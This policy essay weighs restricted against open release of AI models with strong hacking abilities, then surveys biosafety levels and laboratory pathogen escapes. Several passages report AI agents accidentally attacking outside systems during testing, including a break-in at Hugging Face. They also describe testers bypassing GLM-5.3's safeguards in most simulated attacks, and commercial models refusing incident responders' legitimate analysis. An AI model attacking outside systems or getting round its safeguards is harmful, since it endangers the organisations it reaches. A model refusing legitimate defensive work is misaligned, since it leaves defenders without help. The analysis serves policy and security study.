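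The ledger also leaves out a large part of the programme. In *Glasswing*, written for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's critique with Anthropic's own data and found that only some of the critique holds up. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, nothing appears in the ledger. The figure of 217 therefore covers the part of Glasswing where repairs were always going to be slowest, and it is unfair to Anthropic to quote it as the result of the whole programme. The figure of 10,000 relies on Anthropic's word.

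VulnCheck's criticism of quality is harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says 94.2% of its checked findings are real, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through Anthropic's newer scanning service. Curl is a single project, and reviewers can correctly confirm a bug that maintainers do not consider a security problem, but someone at curl still had to read all 34 reports.

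Delay caused some of the waste. By September Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a finding waits in the backlog, the more likely this becomes, because other people with capable models are searching the same code. The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,654 may have the same cause, or Anthropic may have started to sort its findings properly.

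Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that by 8 October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of over 29,000 possible flaws. The new service gives free scans to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers at least want the reports. VulnCheck objects that it also leaves them to do the checking. Two days earlier, Anthropic had merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts welcomed faster discovery but still saw repair as the bottleneck. Giving more people access to the model will probably lengthen the queue of flaws awaiting repair unless some of those people also write patches.

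Defenders used the head start unevenly. Large companies with their own security staff seem to have used it well. Most open-source projects had time to learn that their software had flaws, but could not repair them in two or three months.

### More attacks, and nothing to compare them with

Attacks increased despite the restrictions. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

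Of the two sources of access, only resold access is a failure of the restrictions, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not control other developers' open models. The NCSC's remark about good practice suggests that most attackers did not need the obscure flaws that Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding. They could succeed against organisations that had neglected ordinary precautions, a problem Glasswing was not designed to fix.

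Neither the rise in attacks nor their lack of originality shows whether the restricted releases worked, because there is no comparison case in which the same models were released to everyone at once. Nobody knows how many attacks would have resulted if everyone had received Mythos Preview in April, or how many more flaws defenders would have repaired if all of them had had the model from the start. The timing of the rise does not help much either, because open models, the public versions of restricted models and the attackers' own tools all improved during the same months.

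VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws has the same problem. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired before anyone exploited them, so a low number is consistent with success, although VulnCheck treats it as a sign that the findings were underwhelming.

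A partial comparison might still be possible. Researchers could compare how often attackers later broke into open-source projects that Anthropic scanned early and similar ones that it scanned late or not at all. They would have to account for Anthropic having chosen important projects, which attract more attackers. They would also need to know when maintainers repaired each flaw, and the ledger is a poor source for dates. By September Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk, so the date a finding appears to have become public can be wrong.

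## When is isolation the better choice, and when is gradual release?

Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if every model had been released to everyone at once, so the choice between isolation and gradual release still depends partly on argument. Few people defend either extreme. The disagreement is mostly about how long a developer should hold back a model's most dangerous abilities, and whether doing so achieves much when other companies will soon offer the same abilities.

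### Arguments for strict limits

The main argument for strict limits is that a developer who delays a release can still go ahead later, but can never take back weights it has published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) concludes that publishing the weights of a model skilled at hacking creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that accidents are also a problem, because people who train an open model further for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards without noticing, and standard tests often miss the change. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but thought that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

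The best reply on hacking comes from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In autumn 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, with more break-ins but no sudden leap in danger. Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that Lambert considered about as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. On 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert still largely believed it but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the software industry works.

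GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of Lambert's claim. By the time Z.ai published the model's weights, the announcement of Mythos Preview had given defenders more than four months' warning, and some large companies had used the time well. An accidental release in April would have given defenders almost no warning. The claim also covers only hacking, where victims can usually restore their systems and repair the flaw, so it does not apply to a model that helps somebody start an epidemic.

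Another argument for isolation is that the danger starts before anyone outside the company can use the model. Several of the accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta happened during tests. By August, the software developer Simon Willison had a label for such cases, *accidental-cyberattacks* (2026).

Such accidents are a good reason to isolate a model during training and testing, but they have little bearing on how long to delay its release to customers. They may even be a reason to avoid a long delay, because unless the developer keeps the model isolated in the meantime, the delay prolongs internal use, when a model often has its widest permissions.

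### Arguments for gradual release

People who favour gradual release point out that nobody can find every fault in advance. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed one that testers had probably not looked for. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of the attacker's real commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A tester who checked only whether the safeguards stopped attackers would have counted the refusals as successes.

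Learning from real use means that somebody suffers the faults it reveals. The argument for learning this way therefore supports releasing a hosted model to a few users first, because the developer can still repair it, but does not support publishing the weights.

Gradual release may also help society adapt, because a series of moderately stronger models lets organisations change their practices a little at a time. Firefox and Google Chrome, for example, have moved to a much faster schedule of weekly updates, although Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, doubt that this is fast enough. But adapting in steps works only if the steps are small, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. Some institutions also adapt far more slowly than attackers. In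 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risks, gives the example of hospitals, which cannot change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

OpenAI argues mainly that defenders need the tools attackers will soon have. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) rejects both unrestricted release and confining the strongest hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. OpenAI reasons that these abilities will almost certainly spread around the world and that criminals will meanwhile use whatever they can get. It therefore considers the present American lead temporary and cares most about how much defenders get done before it ends.

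OpenAI's proposed policy of "controlled acceleration" would give trusted defenders strong models quickly, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. OpenAI would reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries such as security companies, because many small organizations could not run such a model themselves. It would keep the power to tighten safeguards, cut quotas or remove access after launch. The reasoning may be sound even though the policy suits OpenAI's business of selling access to its models.

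*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains on Anthropic's behalf that the company also meant its restricted release to give defenders a head start. In April, the two companies disagreed about how many defenders should get that head start.

### Does unequal access hurt defenders?

Willison considers the Hugging Face case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The attacking agents worked without the usual safeguards, while safeguards obstructed the people investigating the attack. Hugging Face's staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. Willison does not oppose every restriction and had supported Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview.

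Trusted access could in principle have solved this problem. If Hugging Face's staff had already had an account approved for security work, they might have been able to get answers from a commercial model. But they would have needed approval before the attack began, and many organisations don't think about getting it until after an attack.

The case also suggests that the staff needed fewer restrictions more than they needed a stronger model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading models and was still good enough for the work. A developer could help many defenders by relaxing the safeguards on an older model for verified users, which is less risky than giving them its newest one.

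Others want defenders to have the weights. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open projects spread the work of finding, checking, coordinating and distributing repairs across a community, whereas a closed project depends on a single company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos told The Next Web that this was overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

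Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no date for opening their most capable hacking models to unregistered users. In a news report on the GLM-5.3 launch, Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai thinks small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that it added protections, including a system that screens risky requests.

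Those protections were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models that had their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers had similar results. Ament and colleagues, who work with the research group Epoch AI, used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser without triggering a safeguard or a refusal from any company that hosted the model. Two weeks may have been enough to find some of the model's dangers, but it gave the rest of the world little time to fix anything.

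### Power and secrecy

When a model is withheld for a long time, only a few companies and the governments they deal with have the strongest systems. The developer can keep using the model internally, and outsiders learn about this only from what the company decides to publish. The size of the lead is also uncertain. Raschka (2026) compares publicly available models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

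Restricting access to a model can also limit who benefits from it. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, observes that companies are limiting access to models to protect more people, but that some of the resulting fixes are available only with a subscription or membership. Unpaid maintainers may get neither the model nor the fixes.

These objections are serious, but publishing the weights is a drastic response. Outside inspectors could examine a model that the public cannot use, and a law could require its developer to report what the model does inside the company. But governments have so far left most such inspection and reporting voluntary. Official scrutiny is also uneven. The Next Web reports that the White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but apparently does not yet cover open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds that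 Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

### How long does a lead last?

The value of waiting depends on diffusion, the spread of an ability from the first developer to its rivals. Among rivals' models, those with open weights are the easiest to measure. They also matter most for misuse, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

Raschka published the latest general estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on 3 December 2026. The lag is the number of days since a public closed model first matched the open model's score on a broad index of ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so the figure depends on when it is measured. The best American open model,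 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Earlier estimates of the lag in general ability were slightly longer. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In Mozilla's data, this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few months of data are a poor basis for such a forecast.

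Hacking ability matters more for the restricted releases of 2026, and here the lag seems to be longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

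AISI's latest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It came out about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June.

The lag also depends on the task, so criminals who need only the easier skills will not have to wait as long. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of writing exploits. NIST reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

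An ability also becomes cheaper to use as it spreads. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long run of the simulated attack with either of the two closed models it compared. It estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

### What is a head start worth?

A simple model shows what defenders can gain from a lead of this length. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that defenders know of N flaws when a developer gives them a restricted AI model, and that they fix r of them a month. Rivals match the AI model after L months, and attackers can use it from then on. The number of flaws still open at that point is

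N − rL, or zero if that is negative.

With 5,000 flaws, 200 repairs a month and a lead of six months, the result is

5,000 − 200 × 6 = 3,800.

If defenders fix 800 a month, it is

5,000 − 800 × 6 = 200.

| Repairs a month | Open after a 3-month lead | Open after a 6-month lead | Open after a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **200** | 4,400 | 3,800 | 2,600 |
| **800** | 2,600 | 200 | 0 |

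The developer chooses W, the number of months it withholds its own model, but its rivals determine L. Attackers get a comparable model after W months or L months, whichever is shorter. If L is six and defenders fix 200 flaws a month, a developer that waits three months leaves 4,400 flaws open when attackers get a model, and one that waits six months leaves 3,800. Waiting twelve months also leaves 3,800, because attackers get a rival's model at month six, even though defenders keep fixing flaws after that. Waiting longer than L therefore adds no protection against rivals' models, while the losses to everyone who could have used the developer's model keep growing.

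This calculation overstates the case for waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a public release gives attackers full use of the model. If the developer hosts the model and its safeguards hold, attackers get much less, so the developer can release it before L without giving up much of the head start.

When repair rates are low, fixing flaws faster helps more than extending the lead. If defenders fix 200 flaws a month, an extra month of lead lets them fix 200 more, while fixing an extra 100 a month adds 600 within the same six months. A developer can also pay for faster repairs, by funding maintainers or sending them tested patches along with its reports.

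The true repair rate for open-source software may be far below 200 a month. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 repairs after seven months, or about 31 a month. That is an undercount, but at that rate only 186 of the 5,000 flaws would be repaired in six months. Checking reports takes much of the available effort. OpenUK notes that GitHub, the main website for sharing code, made more than 6,000 decisions a month on security advisories in the spring of 2026 and still received more reports than it could review.

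When r is close to zero, the lead makes almost no difference to the final number, and defenders end up about as exposed as they were at the start. Some old devices no longer receive updates, for instance, and no software patch protects people from a new pathogen. The lead still delays the harm by L months, which has some value. Only a longer L would improve things much, and no developer can lengthen L by holding back its own model. That would take an agreement or a law that also bound the companies that publish weights.

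### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats all flaws as equally important, but an attacker may need only one, and the 200 that remain in the favourable case could include the worst. The calculation also holds N constant, but stronger models find more flaws and programmers write new ones.

A more serious omission is that a repair can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and a capable model can work out the flaw from the correction. Ament and colleagues tested this on Firefox with GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparatory research, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer once the user visited a prepared website. Similar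 attacks on Chrome failed. A flaw that the formula counts as fixed may therefore be most dangerous in the days before users install the update.

Sometimes attackers need even less than a published patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. Maintainers normally keep a flaw secret among themselves until they have a patch, but this is less useful if a rumour is enough to find the flaw. The more people who share a head start, the more likely a rumour is to get out.

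Many attackers also don't wait for L. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes one person who directed a few hundred AI agents against print-management software at the end of August. Using a cheap open-weight model and two flaws that had been public for four days, the agents broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) points out that researchers without a model like Mythos can find many of the same flaws. Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that less capable models that criminals can run privately are the greater danger.

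Some omitted factors favour defenders. Defenders, like attackers, can use the rival's model when it arrives, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Repairs continue after L, and attackers never target most flaws. The developer also partly controls L, because better protection against weight theft and distillation would slow some rivals.

On balance, the omissions probably make a head start look more valuable than it is, at least for software whose users are slow to install updates. There is still a case for a head start when a company repairs its own products and updates them automatically.

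### Which limit suits which danger?

Isolation is the better choice when the model itself might cause the harm, when testers have removed its safeguards, or when nobody yet knows what it can do. Gradual release works better when the harm depends on who is using the model, provided the developer can still withdraw it and defenders can make good use of the time before wider release. A developer will usually need both, and should require different evidence before relaxing each.

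| Danger | Most suitable limit | When to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| **A model attacks outside systems during training or testing** | Isolation, with an air gap for the riskiest tests | When safeguards are on and the model has behaved well under close monitoring |
| **Ordinary faults harm users** | Gradual release of a hosted model, starting with low-stakes work | When failures in the current group are rare and small |
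| **Criminals use the model for hacking** | Early access for defenders who can make repairs, and safeguards for everyone else | When repairs have slowed to a trickle or rivals have caught up, whichever comes first |
| **Someone uses the model to cause a harm that nobody can repair** | No public access to the dangerous ability and no open weights, under rules that also bind rivals | Only when a working defence exists |
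| **An intruder steals the weights** | Isolation of the servers that hold them, with a tight limit on outgoing data | When equally capable weights are already public |
| **A rival copies the model through distillation** | Checks on accounts and monitoring of unusual use | When the model is no longer ahead |
| **A company uses a powerful model out of public sight** | Outside inspection and compulsory reporting, since neither isolation nor slow release helps | When the company no longer uses the model |

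## How does biological containment work, and how often does it fail?

Biologists have spent half a century isolating dangerous organisms and deciding when to relax the isolation. Their field now has written standards, committees that approve experiments, and a long record of accidents, though that record has more gaps than one might expect.

The main American standard is the BMBL, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. It describes four biosafety levels, each of which includes everything required at the lower levels. The table draws mainly on ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the sixth edition from the biosafety profession's association.

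| Level | Typical work | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BSL-1** | Teaching with harmless bacteria | Hand-washing, no food or drink, safe handling of needles, disinfected surfaces | Gloves | An ordinary laboratory with good lighting |
| **BSL-2** | Growing *Salmonella* | Limited access, a health programme for staff | A biosafety cabinet for anything that might splash or form a mist | Self-closing doors that lock |
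| **BSL-3** | Growing tuberculosis bacteria | Controlled access, sealed double containers for live material that leaves | A cabinet for all work with live organisms, closed-front gowns, respirators if needed | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, yearly tests |
| **BSL-4** | Growing Ebola virus | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on leaving, daily checks of life-support systems | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

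A biosafety cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench with filtered airflow that keeps organisms away from the worker's face. If a technician in a BSL-3 lab drops a tube of tuberculosis bacteria inside the cabinet, the cabinet should contain the spill. If the tube breaks on the floor, the technician may inhale some bacteria, but the room's inward airflow and double doors should keep the rest out of the corridor. People outside are at risk only if several layers of containment fail or if an infected worker goes home. But the layers are less independent than they look, because the same staff operate all of them and the same managers pay for their upkeep.

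### How a laboratory arrives at a level

The risk of laboratory work depends on the organism, what people do with it and how competent they are. People often talk about "a BSL-3 virus", as if the biosafety level were a property of the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) partly blames earlier editions of its own laboratory manual, which sorted organisms into four risk groups and laboratories into four levels. Many readers concluded that an organism in group 3 always needs a level 3 laboratory.

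The bacterium that causes scrub typhus, for example, is in risk group 3. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* quotes the BMBL's fifth edition, which recommended BSL-2 for testing blood for antibodies or staining a sample on a slide. The manual recommended BSL-3 for growing the bacterium in eggs or cell cultures and for grinding up the tissue of infected animals. Growing the bacterium produces far more of it, and grinding infected tissue can put it into the air.

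CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* therefore sets out a risk assessment in six steps. The laboratory first identifies the dangers of the organism, such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists, and then the dangers of the procedure. It chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions, and has a biosafety professional or a committee review the choice. It then checks that the staff are skilled enough and the equipment works, and it repeats the assessment as the work changes. The manual explains that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions, and it stresses that it is advice and not regulation.

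Some specialists think that the levels have made laboratories complacent. Salerno and Gaudioso, quoted in Hadshar's 2023 survey of biosafety standards for the consultancy Arb Research, complain that ready-made levels have almost eliminated the careful, case-by-case assessments of the 1960s. The WHO has moved further than the BMBL towards case-by-case assessment, replacing its own four levels with core requirements, heightened measures and maximum containment. But fixed levels are easier to check. An inspector can easily see whether a room has two sets of doors, while a risk assessment depends on the judgement of people who want the experiment to go ahead.

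### Who approves, registers and reports?

The BMBL is only advice, but American laboratories have binding duties that depend on who funds the work and which organism it involves.

An institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, must follow the NIH Guidelines. It must register an institutional biosafety committee with NIH, which reviews the experiments and the containment proposed for each. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), institutions must report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately if they happen at the higher containment levels. The committees must also publish the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

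These duties depend on the technique used rather than the danger, so research on a natural pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes to replace the Guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards. NIH took comments until 19 October. It planned to publish the final policy in the autumn, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026).

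The select agent rules are stricter. A select agent is an organism or toxin on a government list of those that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. IAPS's *Catching bugs* explains that anyone who works with one must register with CDC or with APHIS, the Agriculture Department's inspection service for animals and plants, and accept inspections. Each worker also needs approval after an FBI background check, and the laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

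In the mid-1990s a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to possession and use, starting in 2003. The programme therefore began as a biosecurity measure, but its inspections also deal with accidents.

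IAPS thinks the programme has probably done some good, because the government has suspended or revoked at least ten registrations since the early 2000s. This is modest evidence, since such a small number could mean either that most laboratories behave well or that inspectors rarely impose these penalties. The list can also do harm. Hadshar cites the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman, who argue that an organism is more likely to be listed if no treatment exists, and that the paperwork may then discourage people from developing one.

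Privately funded work on a new, unlisted organism can escape both the Guidelines and the select agent rules. According to Hadshar, a rich person in the United States could legally build a dangerous flu virus in a basement if the purpose were peaceful. This is slightly overstated, because the select agent list includes some flu viruses, such as a reconstruction of the 1918 strain.

### From a moratorium to routine work

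The Guidelines were a response to a technique biologists developed in the early 1970s for cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to another's. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could spread or make people ill.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some of this work. They were mainly worried about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. All researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous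 experiments should wait.

In 1976, NIH turned these recommendations into its Guidelines, which required both physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four grades, P1 to P4, much like the later biosafety levels. Biological containment meant using host organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One specially bred strain of *E. coli* needed a cell-wall ingredient that it could not get in the human gut, and its cells burst without it.

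For the middle grade of biological containment, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to keep the inserted DNA going under natural conditions. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so if someone spilled one down the sink, the expected number would be

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10.

Ten is far fewer than a billion, but it is not zero, so the Guidelines combined a weak host with a secure room. They also let researchers trade some of one protection for more of the other. Researchers could experiment with primate DNA in a P4 laboratory using a host of this middle grade, or in a P3 laboratory using a host whose weakness animal tests had confirmed.

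NIH then relaxed the rules in steps. A revision at the end of 1978 lowered the containment required for many experiments. By 1981 NIH had exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. Hadshar notes that the scientists behind the original rules had intended them to loosen gradually if the work proved safe.

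Several years without an accident were weak evidence that the organisms were harmless, because good containment could also have explained the record. Direct tests were more informative. In one, which NIH ran under its strictest containment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected. Containment let researchers do such an experiment safely, and the results justified relaxing it. The strict rules of 1976 and the looser ones of 1982 are therefore best understood as parts of a single policy.

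The scientists also had an interest in the outcome. One of the organisers told Hadshar that the Asilomar recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the issue away from Congress and the public. NIH's position was also awkward, because it funded the research it oversaw. Nelson Wivel saw no evidence that this had significantly compromised either role, but he was not a neutral judge, since he had run the NIH office in charge of the Guidelines.

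Companies were less of a problem than critics had feared. The Guidelines did not bind companies, but companies reportedly followed them more carefully than most universities did. Berg thought companies complied because they feared that neighbours might picket a plant that openly ignored the rules.

The feared danger of recombinant DNA fortunately turned out to be small. For organisms already known to be dangerous, new evidence can also lead to tighter rules. The sixth edition of the BMBL, for example, moved most work on samples contaminated with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, up to BSL-3.

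### Five escapes

The most useful recent review of accidents is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023). They searched journals, databases and news reports, and found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. They also found 16 escapes, in which an organism got past a containment barrier. In 12 of these, it reached the outside environment.

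The table shows five of the worst. The numbers of people are from Blacksell and colleagues, who count anyone who might have come into contact with the virus as exposed.

| Escape | Cause | Spread | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SARS, Singapore, August 2003** | A student worked with a sample of another virus that SARS had contaminated | 1 infected, 84 exposed | About two weeks after exposure |
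| **SARS, Taiwan, December 2003** | A researcher cleaned up a spill without adequate protection | 1 infected, 74 exposed | About 11 days after exposure |
| **SARS, Beijing, spring 2004** | Staff handled virus that they wrongly believed they had killed | 11 infected, 747 exposed | About four weeks after a student fell ill |
| **Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, August 2007** | Contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains | Livestock on eight farms | About two weeks after the probable leak |
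| **Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, mid-2019** | A vaccine factory used expired disinfectant | 10,528 infected | About four months after the leak began |

The SARS escapes came soon after the 2003 epidemic ended, when laboratories were the most likely place for a new one to start. Higher biosafety levels did not prevent them. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* traces the Singapore and Beijing infections to BSL-3 laboratories and the Taiwanese one to a BSL-4 laboratory. The virus spread further only in Beijing, where an infected student passed it to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected others.

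At Pirbright, a government-funded animal health institute and a vaccine company shared a site and its drains. People there had known for some time that the pipes needed work but had not agreed on who would pay. The authorities also missed some infections. In September, days after they had declared the outbreak over, vets confirmed the disease on another farm.

The Lanzhou leak was the largest by far. The factory was making an animal vaccine, and its disinfectant had expired, so live bacteria survived in the waste gas and drifted over the neighbourhood. Brucellosis causes fever and joint pain that can last for months, but it seldom kills and hardly ever passes between people. A contagious germ could have done far more damage in four months.

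In all five cases, the first clear warning came from a sick person, a sick animal or a blood test rather than a laboratory alarm or inspection. This limits how quickly anyone can react, because an infection takes days or weeks to cause symptoms. An escape that makes nobody ill may never be detected. In July 2014, staff moving laboratories on the NIH campus in Maryland found old vials of smallpox virus in a cold store. Nobody had been infected, and the vials had gone unnoticed until then.

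### People, pipes and procedures

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3% of the 309 infections to procedural errors, such as poor training, the wrong protective equipment or sniffing a culture dish. Needle injuries account for another 7.4% and spills for 7.1%.

The first figure depends heavily on one germ, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the infections. Of these, 109 occurred in a single American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical ones, and 150 of the 154 were due to procedural errors. Among the other 155 infections, about 64, or 41%, were due to procedural errors. That is still the largest category, but procedural errors account for a majority of infections only when this germ is included.

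The pattern is clearer for the escapes. Of the 16, ten had a procedural cause, only one (Pirbright) had an engineering cause, and five had no stated cause. But the two categories are hard to separate. Lanzhou, where a factory kept using expired disinfectant, counts as a procedural error, but its problem was much like that at Pirbright, where drains went unrepaired. Both sites had containment that was adequate on paper but failed to maintain it.

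Experience does not seem to offer much protection. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine infections, mostly among highly educated people who had worked with pathogens for years. Better practices can make a large difference, however. In an early study of 50 laboratory typhoid infections, 16 of the 23 whose cause was known came from mouth pipetting, which involved sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Laboratories have since abandoned this practice.

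Better containment also seems to help. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 involved a death and 148 led to an outbreak of at least five cases. Deaths depended mostly on how dangerous the organism was, while outbreaks depended more on how and where people worked. Deaths and outbreaks were both less likely in laboratories with higher containment. Both were more likely when pathogens in samples were not fully killed, or when wastewater or contaminated air leaked, which fits the incidents at Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou.

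Their results describe the outcomes of known accidents, so they cannot show how often accidents occur. They also span 125 years, combining modern laboratories with ones that had no safety cabinets.

### How many accidents are missing from the record?

Calculating how often containment fails requires the number of failures and the amount of work during which they could have happened, but both figures are usually missing.

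Laboratories have little reason to publicise their accidents, and Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data may be only the "tip of the iceberg". Even an honest laboratory can miss an infection if the same disease is circulating locally. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that every existing list is incomplete, and that the American share of known accidents is inflated because people there can request official records. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in Blacksell's review, probably more because of this access to records than because its laboratories are careless.

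Canadian data give a rough idea of the undercount, because licensed laboratories there are legally required to report incidents. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in public sources covering almost 22 years. El Jaouhari and colleagues counted nine in six years, mostly from the same period. Their annual rate is roughly ten times as high, at 1.5 infections a year compared with about 0.14. The counts are small and the two studies may define an infection differently, so the ratio could easily be five or twenty, and applying it to other countries would be unwise.

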